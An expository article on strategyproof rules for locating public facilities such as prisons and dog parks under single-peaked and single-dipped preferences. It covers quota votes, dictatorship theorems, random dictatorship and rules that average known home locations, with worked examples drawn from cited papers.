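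The same proof covers any number of residents when the range has three sites. Suppose the rule selects site 2 for some set of reports. A resident who ranks site 2 last would gain from any other outcome, so she can't change it by misreporting. The outcome therefore stays the same if she moves site 2 up to second place in her report and keeps her favourite first. Once all such residents do this, one camp reports 1-2-3 and the other reports 3-2-1. Neither camp is empty, since otherwise everyone would prefer the same end to site 2. Because the rule is group strategyproof, we can treat one camp as Ann and the other as Bea.

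Manjunath also studied roads that have no end. Efficiency means little there, because there is always a site further out. Even so, the range of every strategyproof rule has a leftmost and a rightmost site. Suppose the range had no rightmost site, and let every resident have her dip at some site $s$ in the range and prefer any site to the right of $s$ to any site to the left. Wherever the rule builds, the range contains a site further right that all the residents prefer, and they could get it by misreporting together.

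### Voting between two sites

A strategyproof rule for a prison must therefore be either constant or some kind of vote between two sites. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues describe the vote using a list of *decisive* coalitions, which the planner chooses. The prison goes to the left site exactly when the residents who prefer it include every member of at least one decisive coalition. The rules for a school use the same kind of coalition lists, but here they are needed only to choose between the two sites.

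If the rule is anonymous, only the number of votes matters. Between two alternatives, the anonymous strategyproof rules are exactly the quota rules, a result that Gallo (2024), in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, attributes to a 1983 work by Moulin. The planner fixes a number $k$ in advance, and the prison goes to 100 if at least $k$ residents vote for 100, and to 0 otherwise.

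Suppose five residents care only about distance.

| Resident | Home | Distance from a prison at 0 | Distance from a prison at 100 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

With a quota of three, the prison goes to 100. No one can gain by changing her vote, because A, B and C already have their favourite site, and D and E are already voting for 0, which they prefer. No group can gain either, because moving the prison to 0 would require at least one of A, B and C to switch, and she would be worse off. With a quota of four, the prison goes to 0, and A, B and C cannot change that.

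The rule can also give some residents more power than others. The planner might put the prison at 0 if E and at least one other resident vote for 0, or if the other four all do. In the example, D and E vote for 0, so the prison goes there even though the other three residents oppose it. If D voted for 100 instead, E's vote alone would not be enough, and the prison would go to 100.

On the ballot, residents should report which of the two sites they prefer, as in a two-site vote on a school, because a resident's dip (the location where she least wants the prison) may not determine her preference between the sites.

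A rule can be strategyproof even if the planner offers two sites other than the ends of the street, such as 20 and 70. But if everyone's dip is at 90, they would all prefer the prison at 0 to either site. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule for residents with single-dipped preferences is Pareto efficient only if both ends of the street are possible outcomes, and that a vote between the ends is always efficient.

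A majority vote between the two ends of the street also selects a Condorcet winner when the number of residents is odd. More than half the residents prefer the winning end to every other site, so it wins every pairwise vote.

### When the middle would be the best compromise

A site that wins a majority vote against every other site can still be a bad choice. Suppose three residents live at 0 and two at 100, and the harm from the prison falls quickly with distance. A resident loses 100 if the prison is next door, 4 if it is 50 units away and nothing if it is 100 units away. The majority votes to put the prison at 100, where the two residents lose 200 between them. At 0, the total loss would be 300. At 50, all five residents would lose 4 each, for a total of 20.

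The site at 50 is also Pareto efficient, because moving the prison in either direction brings it closer to someone. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, give the same kind of example with four sites and two residents who rank them in opposite orders. The need for honest reports, combined with the planner's wish to keep both ends available, rules out the middle of the street, which efficiency alone would allow.

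The planner could build at 50 without asking anyone, or hold a vote between 50 and 100. Either would be strategyproof, but she would have to guess where the residents live. If all five live at 50, the constant rule of building at 50 puts the prison exactly where they live, although every other site on the street would be better for all of them.

How much she loses depends on how harm varies with distance. If each resident's gain equals the distance from her home to the prison, the total gain is always largest at one of the ends. In the vote with residents A to E, the five distances add up to 270 for a prison at 100, 230 at 0 and only 100 at 50. With gains of this kind, a rule loses nothing by never choosing the middle, though a majority can still choose the worse end.

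### Two towns with nobody in between

The limit of two outcomes depends on residents being free to have any single-dipped preference. Suppose a road connects a town at 0 with a town at 100, nobody lives in between, and the planner knows that everyone cares only about the prison's distance from their home. Then only two preferences are possible. People at 0 want the prison as far right as possible, and people at 100 want it as far left as possible.

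The planner can then build the prison at $100k/n$, where $k$ of the $n$ residents say they live at 0. If three residents live at 0, two live at 100, and all tell the truth, the prison goes to 60. A resident at 0 who claimed to live at 100 would move it to 40, and a resident at 100 who claimed to live at 0 would move it to 80. Either lie would bring the prison closer to the liar's home, so every resident does best by telling the truth, and the planner gets a compromise.

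Basu Mallik and colleagues prove the general principle for agents who each have one of two exactly opposite preferences over a row of outcomes. A rule is strategyproof if and only if switching an agent's report never moves the outcome against the direction of the new report. Such a rule is also group strategyproof. If a group moves the outcome to the right by misreporting, any members who prefer left are worse off, so a group that gains must contain only agents who prefer right. But those agents would already be reporting that preference, and switching away from it never moves the outcome to the right.

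Without anonymity, the planner can have even more outcomes. With two residents and four sites, she could use this rule:

| Who wants the prison further right | Site |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| Only the second resident | 2 |
| Only the first resident | 3 |
| Both | 4 |

Whatever the other resident does, each resident moves the prison to the right by asking for it to be further right, so neither has a reason to lie. With $n$ residents, there are $2^n$ possible groups who want it further right. The planner can give each group its own site, as long as each group's site is further right than those of the smaller groups it contains. Three residents allow eight outcomes and ten allow 1,024.

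According to Basu Mallik and colleagues, Peremans and Storcken proved in 1999 that a strategyproof rule on any domain of single-dipped preferences has at most $2^n$ outcomes. Shrinking the domain can raise or lower the number of outcomes a rule can have. With two residents and three sites, the domain of all four single-dipped rankings allows two outcomes, and the domain with only 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 allows all three. If 1-2-3 is the only admissible ranking, the reports cannot vary, so the outcome is always the same.

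The two-town rule therefore depends on what the planner knows. If people may also live midway along the road, and may have any single-dipped preference, Ann can use her trick. She lives in one of the towns and the middle is her second choice, but she can claim that it is the worst site.

### A prison somewhere in a region

The planner can always hold a vote between the two ends of a street, but in a plane, whether anything similar is possible depends on the shape of the region. Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2012), in *On the location of public bads*, studied regions with straight edges and residents who care only about straight-line distance. They required rules to be strategyproof and *Pareto optimal*, which here means that no other site is at least as far from everyone's dip as the chosen site and further from someone's.

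Their answer depends on what they call *single-best* points. A point is single-best if it is the unique furthest point from at least one possible dip in the region. Only corners can be single-best, though not every corner is. If the region has exactly two single-best points, or exactly four that form a rectangle, some strategyproof and Pareto optimal rules have no dictator. Otherwise, every such rule is dictatorial, and the prison always goes as far as possible from one fixed resident's dip.

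In a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (50, 80), all three angles are acute, and each corner is the furthest point for some residents. Depending on where a resident lives, she may rank the corners in any of the six possible orders. Once we know that the rule always selects a corner, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it has a dictator. If we lower the top corner to (50, 20), the triangle becomes flat, and that corner is no longer anyone's furthest point. A majority vote between (0, 0) and (100, 0) is then strategyproof and Pareto optimal, much as it would be on a street. For flat regions in general, Öztürk and colleagues show that the rules are votes by decisive coalitions between the two single-best points, under some mild assumptions about ties.

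In a rectangle, the planner can hold two majority votes, one between east and west and one between north and south. Suppose the region is 100 units wide and 60 units high, and three residents live at (20, 10), (30, 50) and (80, 20). Two of them live in the western half, so the prison goes east, and two live in the southern half, so it goes north, to the corner at (100, 60). That is about 94 units from the first resident, 71 from the second and 45 from the third. A resident's two votes don't interfere with each other, because whether east or west puts the prison farther from her doesn't depend on how far north it is.

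The outcome is Pareto optimal because at least one resident is on the winning side of both votes and gets the corner furthest from her home. Such a resident always exists because any two majorities among an odd number of residents overlap. In this example, she is the resident at (20, 10).

The overlap of majorities also helps explain why other shapes lead to a dictator. Öztürk and colleagues call a coalition decisive if it can secure a furthest point for its members whenever they all report the same dip. They show that with three or more single-best points, either a coalition or the rest of the residents must be decisive. Unless the single-best points form a rectangle, the members that two decisive coalitions have in common are also decisive. If no single resident were decisive, then for each resident, everyone else together would form a decisive coalition. No resident belongs to all of these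 coalitions, so taking their common members one coalition after another would eventually make the empty coalition decisive, which is impossible. One resident must therefore be decisive alone. This argument doesn't apply to majority voting in the rectangle, because the common members of two decisive coalitions may not be decisive there. A and B can win together, and so can B and C, but B can't win alone.

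The square is the only regular polygon that avoids dictatorship. Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2013) proved in *Strategy-proof location of a public bad on a disc* that dictatorship is also unavoidable on a disc. This is unsurprising because regular polygons with many sides approximate a disc, but the earlier proof relied on a finite number of corners, so the disc needed a separate proof.

These dictatorship results require Pareto optimality. Without it, a planner can pick any two points in a disc or an acute triangle and hold a majority vote between them. The vote is strategyproof, but for some arrangements of homes every resident would be better off with a third site.

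### Selecting both ends

Lahiri and Storcken (2019), in *Strategy-proof location of public bads in an interval*, let the planner place any finite number of disliked facilities, such as prisons, on a segment. Residents care about distance and compare the facilities they mind most first. The strategyproof and Pareto optimal rules still place every facility at one end or the other, using a form of voting in which extra support for an end never counts against it.

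Basu Mallik and colleagues consider rules that select a set of sites, such as a shortlist, so they need assumptions about how residents compare sets. A set becomes better for a resident if one of its sites is replaced with one she prefers, or if a site is added that she prefers to everything already in it. It becomes worse if a site is added that she likes less than everything already in it. These assumptions don't settle every comparison. A resident who ranks four sites in the order 1, 4, 3, 2 might prefer {1, 2}, which contains her favourite, or {3, 4}, which avoids her least favourite.

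The open comparisons matter when the planner must choose a fixed-length stretch of neighbouring sites. If all residents compare stretches by their best site first, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can again select only the stretches at the two ends of the street, and if it is also anonymous, it is a quota rule. If a lie counts as profitable only when every admissible way of comparing sets ranks its outcome above the truthful one, fewer lies count, and a strategyproof rule may be able to select a stretch in the middle. The paper's example covers only one set of reports and assumes what outcome each resident's lies would produce, so it is not a complete rule.

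For sets of any size, the paper adds a condition called *top-selection*, which allows a site in the selected set only if it is some resident's favourite. With single-dipped preferences, this leaves only {0}, {100} and {0, 100}. A resident whose favourite is 100 ranks them {100}, {0, 100}, {0}, and a resident whose favourite is 0 ranks them in reverse. As in the two towns, there are two opposite preferences over a row of outcomes, so a third outcome is possible.

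With anonymity, the rule has two quotas, $q_1 \le q_2$. If fewer than $q_1$ residents want 100, the rule selects only 0. If at least $q_2$ want it, the rule selects only 100. In between, it selects both. For five residents with quotas of 2 and 4:

| Residents who want 100 | Selected sites |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 and 100 |
| 4 or 5 | 100 |

Residents A to E, who split three to two, would get both ends. If the quotas are equal, the rule never selects both ends, so it is the ordinary quota rule. Without anonymity, each end has its own list of coalitions that can get it selected, and the two lists must be compatible, so that the rule always selects at least one end. For instance, the rule could select 0 whenever A wants 0, and 100 whenever anyone wants 100.

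Ranking {0, 100} between {0} and {100} makes sense for a shortlist, or for a plan to replace one large prison with two half-sized ones, but not for a plan to add a second full-sized prison, because a resident at 0 with a prison next door gains nothing from another one at 100.

Top-selection is also stronger than efficiency. If three residents live at 0 and two at 100, a prison at 50 is Pareto efficient and does the least harm, but top-selection rules it out because it is nobody's favourite. With quotas of 2 and 4, the rule would instead select both towns.

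## A dog park when the planner knows nothing about the residents

Some residents want a dog park close to home and others want it far away. Suppose the planner doesn't know who likes dogs or where anyone's peak or dip is, though knowing either would allow better rules. The domain then contains every single-peaked and every single-dipped preference, and a resident can report any of them. Achuthankutty and Roy (2017), in *Dictatorship on Top-circular Domains*, give shopping malls and factories as other examples, because some residents care most about a short journey and others about congestion or pollution.

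### Three sites

Three sites in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3, have six possible strict rankings. The middle site can't be last in a single-peaked ranking or first in a single-dipped one.

| Ranking | Single-peaked | Single-dipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | yes | yes |
| 1-3-2 | no | yes |
| 2-1-3 | yes | no |
| 2-3-1 | yes | no |
| 3-1-2 | no | yes |
| 3-2-1 | yes | yes |

Every ranking is at least one of the two, so the mixed domain contains all rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, and any strategyproof rule that can choose each of the three sites must be dictatorial.

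### Why there must be a dictator

*Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) proves the theorem for two agents and then extends it to any number. *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) presents a version that begins with *monotonicity*. This property requires that if the rule selects site $x$ and one resident then changes her report, the rule still selects $x$ as long as every site she had ranked below $x$ stays below it.

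Every strategyproof rule has this property. Suppose a resident's new ranking changed the outcome from $x$ to another site $y$. If her old ranking put $y$ above $x$, a resident who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If it put $y$ below $x$, so does the new ranking, and a resident who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

Therefore, if both residents rank the same site first, the rule selects it. The site is in the range, so some pair of reports leads to it. If the residents then move it to the top of their rankings, one after the other, the outcome stays the same by monotonicity.

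The rule also never selects a site $y$ when both residents prefer another site $x$. If it did, both residents could move $x$ to the top of their reports without changing anything else. No site that had been below $y$ would rise above it, so the rule would still select $y$. But both residents would now rank $x$ first, so the rule would have to select $x$ instead.

Call the residents Ann and Bea, and let Ann report 1-2-3 and Bea 2-1-3. Both rank site 3 last, so the park goes to site 1 or site 2. Suppose it goes to site 1. Ann then wins this disagreement, and we can show that she wins all the others.

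When Ann reports 1-2-3, no report from Bea leads to site 2, because Bea would have used it to get her favourite. If Bea reports 2-3-1 instead, the park still goes to site 1, since site 2 is out of reach and the outcome can't be site 3 when both residents prefer site 2 to it. A resident whose true ranking is 2-3-1 likes site 1 least, so she would gain by lying if another report led to a different site. The park therefore goes to site 1 whatever Bea reports. By monotonicity, the same is true if Ann reports 1-3-2, so Ann gets site 1 whenever she ranks it first.

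This gives her power over the other sites too, because she can always threaten to report site 1 as her favourite. Two more pairs of reports are enough:

| Ann reports | Bea reports | Why not site 1 | Why not the other site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1-2 | 2-3-1 | both prefer 3 to 1 | Ann prefers 1 to 2 and could get 1 | 3 |
| 2-1-3 | 3-2-1 | both prefer 2 to 1 | Ann prefers 1 to 3 and could get 1 | 2 |

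In the first row, Ann can change her report to 3-2-1 and the park stays at site 3, by monotonicity. She now gets her favourite even though Bea's favourite is Ann's second choice, as when Ann reported 1-2-3. The same argument, with sites 1 and 3 swapped, shows that Bea can reach only site 3. In the second row, Ann can change her report to 2-3-1, and the argument applies again. Ann therefore gets her favourite site in every case. If the park had gone to site 2 at the start, Bea would be the dictator by the same argument.

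To add a third resident, Cal, we first require Ann and Bea to submit the same ranking, so the pair acts as one agent. If the two of them could gain by changing their shared report, then Ann or Bea would gain by changing her own report when they switched one at a time, which strategyproofness rules out. By the proof for two agents, either Cal or the pair is a dictator.

Suppose Cal always gets his favourite site when Ann and Bea submit the same ranking. Now suppose his favourite is $c$, but the park goes to another site $d$ when Ann and Bea submit different rankings. Ann could get $c$ by copying Bea's report, so if the rule is strategyproof, Ann's ranking must put $d$ above $c$. But if Bea's true ranking were the same as Ann's, she would get $c$ by reporting it truthfully and could get $d$, which she prefers, by submitting her original report instead. This contradicts strategyproofness, so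 Cal gets his favourite even when Ann and Bea disagree.

If the pair is the dictator, then once Cal's report is fixed, Ann and Bea face a two-person rule, and one of them dictates it. Cal's report can't affect which of them it is. If it could, he would sometimes lie to give the power to the one whose favourite he preferred. The same steps extend the argument to four residents, then five, and so on.

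### More than three sites

With more sites, the mixed domain no longer contains every ranking. We can build a single-peaked ranking from the bottom up. Last place must go to one of the two end sites, next-to-last to one of the two ends of the remaining row, and so on. This gives $2^{m-1}$ rankings for $m$ sites. Reversing a single-peaked ranking gives a single-dipped one, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes, so there are equally many single-dipped rankings. Only two rankings are both single-peaked and single-dipped: the left-to-right order and its reverse. The mixed domain therefore has $2^m - 2$ rankings.

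| Sites | Mixed domain | All rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 |

A smaller domain allows fewer lies, so it might also have allowed new strategyproof rules. Sen points out that his proof doesn't need every ranking, only that any two sites can be somebody's first and second choices, in either order. But the mixed domain fails even this condition with four sites, because nobody can rank site 1 first and site 3 second. If site 1 is a resident's peak, her second choice is site 2, and if she has a dip and likes site 1 best, her second choice is site 2 or site 4.

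Berga and Serizawa (2000), in *Maximal domain for strategy-proof rules with one public good*, asked how far the single-peaked domain could be enlarged on a continuous street before no good rules remained. They call a preference *convex* if, for every site, the sites at least as good as it form an unbroken stretch. Single-peaked preferences are convex, and so is the preference of a resident who is equally happy with any site from 20 to 40 and likes sites less the further they are from that stretch. A resident who likes both ends of the street better than the sites between them does not have a convex preference.

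The paper looks for rules without a *vetoer*, meaning a resident who can block some site whatever the others report. With three residents, the median rule has no vetoer, since any two residents can choose the site by both reporting it as their peak. Under the smallest-peak rule, every resident is a vetoer, since a resident who reports 30 blocks every site to the right of 30. Berga and Serizawa prove that the convex preferences form the largest domain that permits a strategyproof rule without a vetoer, among domains that include at least a small family of single-peaked preferences, such as those based only on distance. The mixed domain goes beyond convex preferences, so every strategyproof rule on it has a vetoer.

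Some domains with non-convex preferences allow rules that have vetoers but no dictator, so the theorem about vetoers does not by itself imply that there is a dictator. Suppose some residents have two favourite sites, such as a home at 20 and a workplace at 80, while the rest have a single peak. The planner could build at the leftmost of all the favourites. This is strategyproof for the same reason as the smallest-peak rule. Morimoto (2011), in *Maximal Domain for Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules in Economies with One Public Good*, gives an example in which a coin toss decides between this rule and its mirror image. For the mixed domain, however, Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues credit Berga and Serizawa, as well as Achuthankutty and Roy, with showing that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility holds.

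Achuthankutty and Roy prove that there is a dictator for any finite number of sites, as long as there are at least three. They link two sites if admissible rankings can put them as the top two in either order. Single-peaked rankings link each site to its neighbours. Single-dipped rankings link the two ends of the street, since a resident who wants the park far away may rank either end first and the other second. Together, these links form a ring that includes every site.

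A ring of links alone does not force a strategyproof rule to have a dictator. Achuthankutty and Roy give an example with four sites, which we can picture as the corners of a square (site 1 in the southwest, 2 in the southeast, 3 in the northeast and 4 in the northwest). The park goes east if either resident's favourite is in the east, and north if either's favourite is in the north. This rule has no dictator, and it is strategyproof on a domain of eight rankings whose links form a ring. Adding the ranking 1-2-3-4, which that domain leaves out, would let a resident gain by lying. If Ann has this ranking and Bea's favourite is site 4, an honest report gives Ann site 4, her last choice, but she can get site 3 by pretending that site 2 is her favourite.

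The theorem therefore also requires the domain to contain the left-to-right ranking and its reverse. To see how the proof uses this condition, suppose there are five sites and Bea reports 1-2-3-4-5. Ann can reach site 1 by ranking it first. The rest of the proof depends on whether she can also reach site 5, which Bea likes least.

If Ann can reach site 5, she can reach every site. If site 4 were missing from her menu and she ranked it first and site 5 second, the park would go to site 5. Bea prefers site 4 to site 5, and could get it by also reporting it as her favourite, which a strategyproof rule can't allow. So site 4 must be on Ann's menu, and the same argument adds sites 3 and 2.

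If Ann can't reach site 5, she can reach only site 1. Suppose Bea switches to a single-dipped ranking with site 1 first and site 5 second. Ann still can't reach site 5. If she could, she would get it by ranking site 5 first and site 1 second, and Bea could then get site 1 by going back to her old report. Now let Ann report 5-4-3-2-1. The outcome must be site 1 or site 5, because Bea ranks site 5 second and could get it by ranking it first. Ann can't reach site 5, so the outcome is site 1. If Bea's true ranking is 1-2-3-4-5, she can therefore get site 1 by submitting the single-dipped ranking, so her honest report must also give her site 1. Ann ranks site 1 last and would have got any other site on her menu, so site 1 must be the only site on it.

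A similar argument shows that if Ann can reach every site when Bea reports 1-2-3-4-5, she can also reach every site when Bea reports 5-4-3-2-1. This makes Ann a dictator. Suppose her favourite is site $j$ and some report by Bea would put the park at another site $k$. One of those two rankings places $k$ above $j$. If that were Bea's true ranking, reporting it would put the park at $j$, so she would gain by submitting the report that leads to $k$. If instead Ann can reach only site 1, Bea gets her favourite even when Ann ranks it last, and the same reasoning makes Bea the dictator. Achuthankutty and Roy use an earlier theorem by Aswal, Chatterji and Sen to extend the result to larger groups.

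The proof needs very few rankings from the mixed domain, just two for each pair of neighbouring sites and two for the pair of end sites. With ten sites that makes 20 rankings, and only the two for the end sites have to be single-dipped. So a planner can't avoid this result by assuming that most kinds of dislike never occur.

A shortlist doesn't help either, unless it has only one or two sites. Removing sites from a single-peaked or single-dipped ranking leaves a ranking of the same kind, so the theorem still applies to the shortlist.

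### Trying to repair the median

Suppose three residents live at 2, 5 and 9 on a street from 0 to 10, and the park goes to the median of their reported locations. The residents at 2 and 9 want it nearby. The resident at 5 dislikes dogs and wants it as far away as possible. If everyone is honest, the park opens at 5, where she lives. If she reports 10, the median moves to 9, four units away. Reporting 0 would move it to 2, only three units away, so she does better by reporting 10.

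The planner could ask residents for their favourite sites instead of their locations. This removes the reason to lie in some cases, but not all. Suppose a resident who wants the park far from her home lives at 5.2. Her favourite site is 0, which is 5.2 units away, while the other end of the street, 10, is 4.8 units away. The other two residents report 2 and 9, and the planner chooses the median. If she honestly reports 0, the park goes to 2, which is 3.2 units from her home. If she reports 10, it goes to 9, which is 3.8 units away. She gains by lying because her favourite site is on one side of her home and the best site she can obtain is on the other.

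The planner could then ask for complete preferences and choose between 2 and 9 on behalf of the resident at 5.2. She would get 9 without having to lie. But the resident at 2, who would be seven units from the park, has a reason to misreport. If she claims to live at 0, the planner chooses between 0 and 9 instead. The resident at 5.2 prefers 0, so the park goes there, two units from the resident who lied.

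### What the planner can still do

The planner can appoint a dictator. The result is Pareto efficient if the dictator is never indifferent between sites, since any change would make her worse off. But nobody else has any influence. If 99 dog owners live at 10 and the dictator lives at 9 and dislikes dogs, the park goes to 0.

A vote between two fixed sites gives everyone a say and is strategyproof for any preferences, but it is not Pareto efficient for a dog park. This is true even if the sites are the two ends of the street, 0 and 10, although that vote would be efficient for a prison. If the residents at 2, 5 and 9 all like dogs, they would all rather have the park at 2 than at 0, and at 9 than at 10, so both results are inefficient.

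The planner can also choose by lottery. Under a *random dictatorship*, each resident has a fixed probability of being drawn, and the park goes to the favourite site of whoever is drawn. A resident's report matters only if she is drawn, and then honesty gets her the site she likes best. Morimoto states the general requirement for lotteries that, for every site, lying must not raise a resident's chance that the park goes to that site or one she likes at least as much. Honesty then maximises her expected utility, however strongly she prefers some sites to others.

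Gibbard proved in 1977 that if all rankings of three or more outcomes are possible, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lottery rules that never select an outcome when everyone prefers another. With three sites, the mixed domain contains every ranking, so this result applies. For a continuous street and at least three residents, Morimoto extends the theorem about vetoers to lotteries. If a strategyproof lottery rule on the mixed domain can select each site with certainty, at least one resident can keep a site's probability below one, even if it is everyone else's favourite.

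In *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, Brandt, Lederer and Tausch call the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows "rather unattractive". A random dictatorship that gives residents equal chances treats them alike before the draw, but it can't choose a compromise. Suppose two dog owners live at 0 and 10, and each would use a park up to six units away. A park at 5 would serve both. The lottery never selects it, because it is nobody's favourite, and one owner always gets a park she won't use.

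If the planner gives up efficiency, she can draw two sites at random and hold a majority vote between them. This is strategyproof because the reports don't affect which sites she draws, and it can select a site in the middle. But she may draw two sites that all the residents dislike.

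## A dog park when homes are known but attitudes are private

A town planning a dog park usually has a list of its residents' addresses. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2018), in *Strategy-proof location of public facilities*, assume that each resident's home is either her peak (the site she likes most) or her dip (the site she likes least), and that the planner knows where she lives. The planner doesn't know whether her home is her peak or her dip, or how she compares sites on opposite sides of it. Knowing the addresses can be enough to allow strategyproof rules that have no dictator, are Pareto efficient and can choose many different sites.

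### Averaging the homes of those who like the park

Mapping Ignorance's *Voting sincerely for public facilities location*, an article about the paper, gives an example. Three residents live at 1, 2 and 3 on a street from 0 to 4. The planner asks each resident whether she likes the park. If anyone says yes, the park goes to the mean of the homes of those who said yes. If nobody does, the residents choose between 0 and 4 by majority vote, with ties going to 4.

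| Who likes the park | Site |
|---|---|
| Only the resident at 1 | 1 |
| Only the resident at 2 | 2 |
| Only the resident at 3 | 3 |
| Those at 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Those at 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Those at 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| All three | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 or 4, by majority |

To see that nobody gains by lying, take a resident who lives at $h$, and suppose that $k$ of the others say they like the park. If $k$ is at least 1, let $m$ be the mean of those $k$ homes. The park goes to $m$ if she says she dislikes it. If she says she likes it, it goes to

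$$\frac{km + h}{k+1} = m + \frac{h - m}{k+1},$$

which is part of the way from $m$ to her home and never past it. If she likes the park, she wants this move, so she should say so. If she dislikes it, the move makes her worse off, so she should again tell the truth. For example, when only the resident at 1 likes the park, the resident at 3 can keep it at 1 or bring it to 2.

If nobody else likes the park, a resident who likes it can have it at her own home, her favourite site. A resident who dislikes it would get her worst site by pretending to like it, so she is better off letting the vote go ahead. In the vote, she has no reason to choose the end she likes less.

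Apart from the vote, the proof only compares a resident's home with other sites, or two sites on the same side of her home, so it holds for all single-peaked and single-dipped preferences, not just those based on distance. This average is strategyproof, while an average of privately known locations is not, because a resident can add her home to the average or leave it out but can't replace it with a more extreme point.

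Other ways of combining the homes work for the same reason. The planner could use the midpoint between the two outermost residents who like the park, which keeps the longest walk among those who like it as short as possible. If these two live at 0 and 2, the park goes to 1. Adding a third who lives at 4 would move the park to 2. Adding a home never moves the midpoint away from that home or past it.

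The rule is Pareto efficient. If anyone likes the park, moving it right of the mean takes it further from the leftmost resident who likes it, and moving it left takes it further from the rightmost. If nobody likes it, the winning end is the favourite site of at least one resident. No resident is a dictator, since the park would not be at her home if she and one neighbour liked it.

In a working paper with the same title, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2015) show that every strategyproof rule on this domain is also group strategyproof, so groups can't gain by lying either. We can check this for the mean. Suppose $k$ residents like the park, the mean of their homes is $m$, and a group's lies move the park right from $m$ to $m'$. Suppose also that $q$ members of the group hide that they like the park and $p$ members pretend to like it. They all gain only if those who hide live to the right of $m$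 and those who pretend live to the left of $m'$.

The reported supporters' distances to the right of $m$, with homes on the left counted as negative, add up to $(k - q + p)(m' - m)$, because $m'$ is the mean of their homes. The $k$ true supporters' distances add up to zero. Leaving out those who hide lowers the total, and each pretender adds less than $m' - m$, so the total is less than $p(m' - m)$. Then $q$ must be larger than $k$, which is impossible because only $k$ residents have a liking to hide. If only the truth or only the lies lead to a vote, the liar who lives furthest from the winning end is worse off. If both lead to a vote, the usual argument for majority voting applies.

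The rule's main weakness is that it ignores everyone who dislikes the park if even one person likes it. If one dog owner and 99 people who dislike dogs all live at 2, the park goes to 2.

### At most two sites after the first question

Mapping Ignorance reports that every strategyproof rule on this domain has the same structure. The planner first asks residents only for their preference types, and the answers narrow the choice to one or two sites. If two remain, the planner asks the residents who live strictly between them which they prefer, and uses their answers to choose.

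If the planner knows whether a resident likes the park, it can work out which of two sites she prefers, unless she lives equally far from both. Suppose the sites are at 1 and 3. A resident at 0 prefers 1 if she likes the park and 3 if she doesn't. A resident at 2 could prefer either site whether or not she likes the park, so the planner has to ask her which one she prefers.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2024), in *The structure of strategy-proof rules*, prove a theorem that explains why no more than two sites remain. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the planner knows only how each agent ranks certain pairs of them, so any ranking consistent with this knowledge is possible. Then every strategyproof rule either has a dictator or can select at most two outcomes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which the planner knows nothing about the agents' rankings.

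The new theorem applies once the residents have reported their types. If the sites are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a resident at 2 who likes the park prefers 2 to every other site, 1 to 0, and 3 to 4. The resident can have any ranking that meets these conditions. For each combination of types, the rest of the procedure must therefore have a dictator or at most two outcomes.

Even a dictator has at most two sites to choose between. If she likes the park, her favourite site is her home if it is available, and otherwise the nearest available site to its left or right. If she dislikes the park, her favourite is the leftmost or rightmost available site. Different residents can be the dictator for different combinations of types, so the rule as a whole doesn't need to have a single dictator.

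The paper gives an example with three sites in a row and one resident living at each. The residents at the two ends have only two possible rankings each, left to right or right to left. The resident in the middle has four, because the middle site is either her first choice or her last. The rule works as follows:

| Resident on the left | Resident on the right | Site |
|---|---|---|
| likes the park | likes the park | middle |
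| likes the park | dislikes it | left |
| dislikes it | likes the park | right |
| dislikes it | dislikes it | middle if the resident there likes the park, otherwise a vote between left and right |

If there is a vote, the left resident votes for the right site and the right resident votes for the left site, so the middle resident decides. She has no influence if either of the others likes the park.

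### What keeps the first answers honest

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz point out that this two-step structure doesn't guarantee strategyproofness, because the second step may give residents a reason to lie in the first. To find out what else the rule needs, we can use the menu test, in which we fix everyone else's reports and list the sites a resident can reach with each answer about her type.

| If she says she dislikes the park | If she says she likes it |
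|---|---|
| One site | One site, which can be her home, the site in the first column or anywhere between them |
| Two sites, one on each side of her home | Only her home, or two sites, one on each side and each at least as close to her home as the site in the first column on that side |

When her report can lead to either of two sites, an honest report must also give her the one she prefers. A rule that meets these conditions for every resident, whatever the others report, is strategyproof.

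To see why the first row is necessary, suppose she lives at 2 and the park goes to 3 if she says she dislikes it. If saying she likes it moved the park to 4, she would say she dislikes it even if she likes it. If it moved the park to 1, some residents who like the park would prefer 3 and would also say they dislike it. Only sites from 2 to 3 avoid both problems.

For the second row, suppose that if she says she dislikes the park, she can choose between 0 and 4. If saying she likes it led only to 1, someone who likes the park but prefers 4 to 1 would lie. For a resident who says she likes it, the planner could instead put the park at 2 or let her choose between 1 and 3, which is useful if there is a lake at 2. A resident who likes the park prefers 1 to 0 and 3 to 4, and one who dislikes it has the opposite preferences, so neither gains by giving the other's answer.

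The reverse arrangement can't work. It would let her choose between 1 and 3 by saying she likes the park, but give her only 4 if she says she dislikes it. She might dislike the park and prefer 1 to 4, in which case she would lie.

### When known homes don't help

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz also study when this domain allows rules that are Pareto efficient, or that have no dictator and more than two possible outcomes. If the planner can build anywhere on a street and there are at least two residents, averaging the homes of those who like the park always meets all these requirements. If only a few sites are available, whether such rules exist can depend on where people live.

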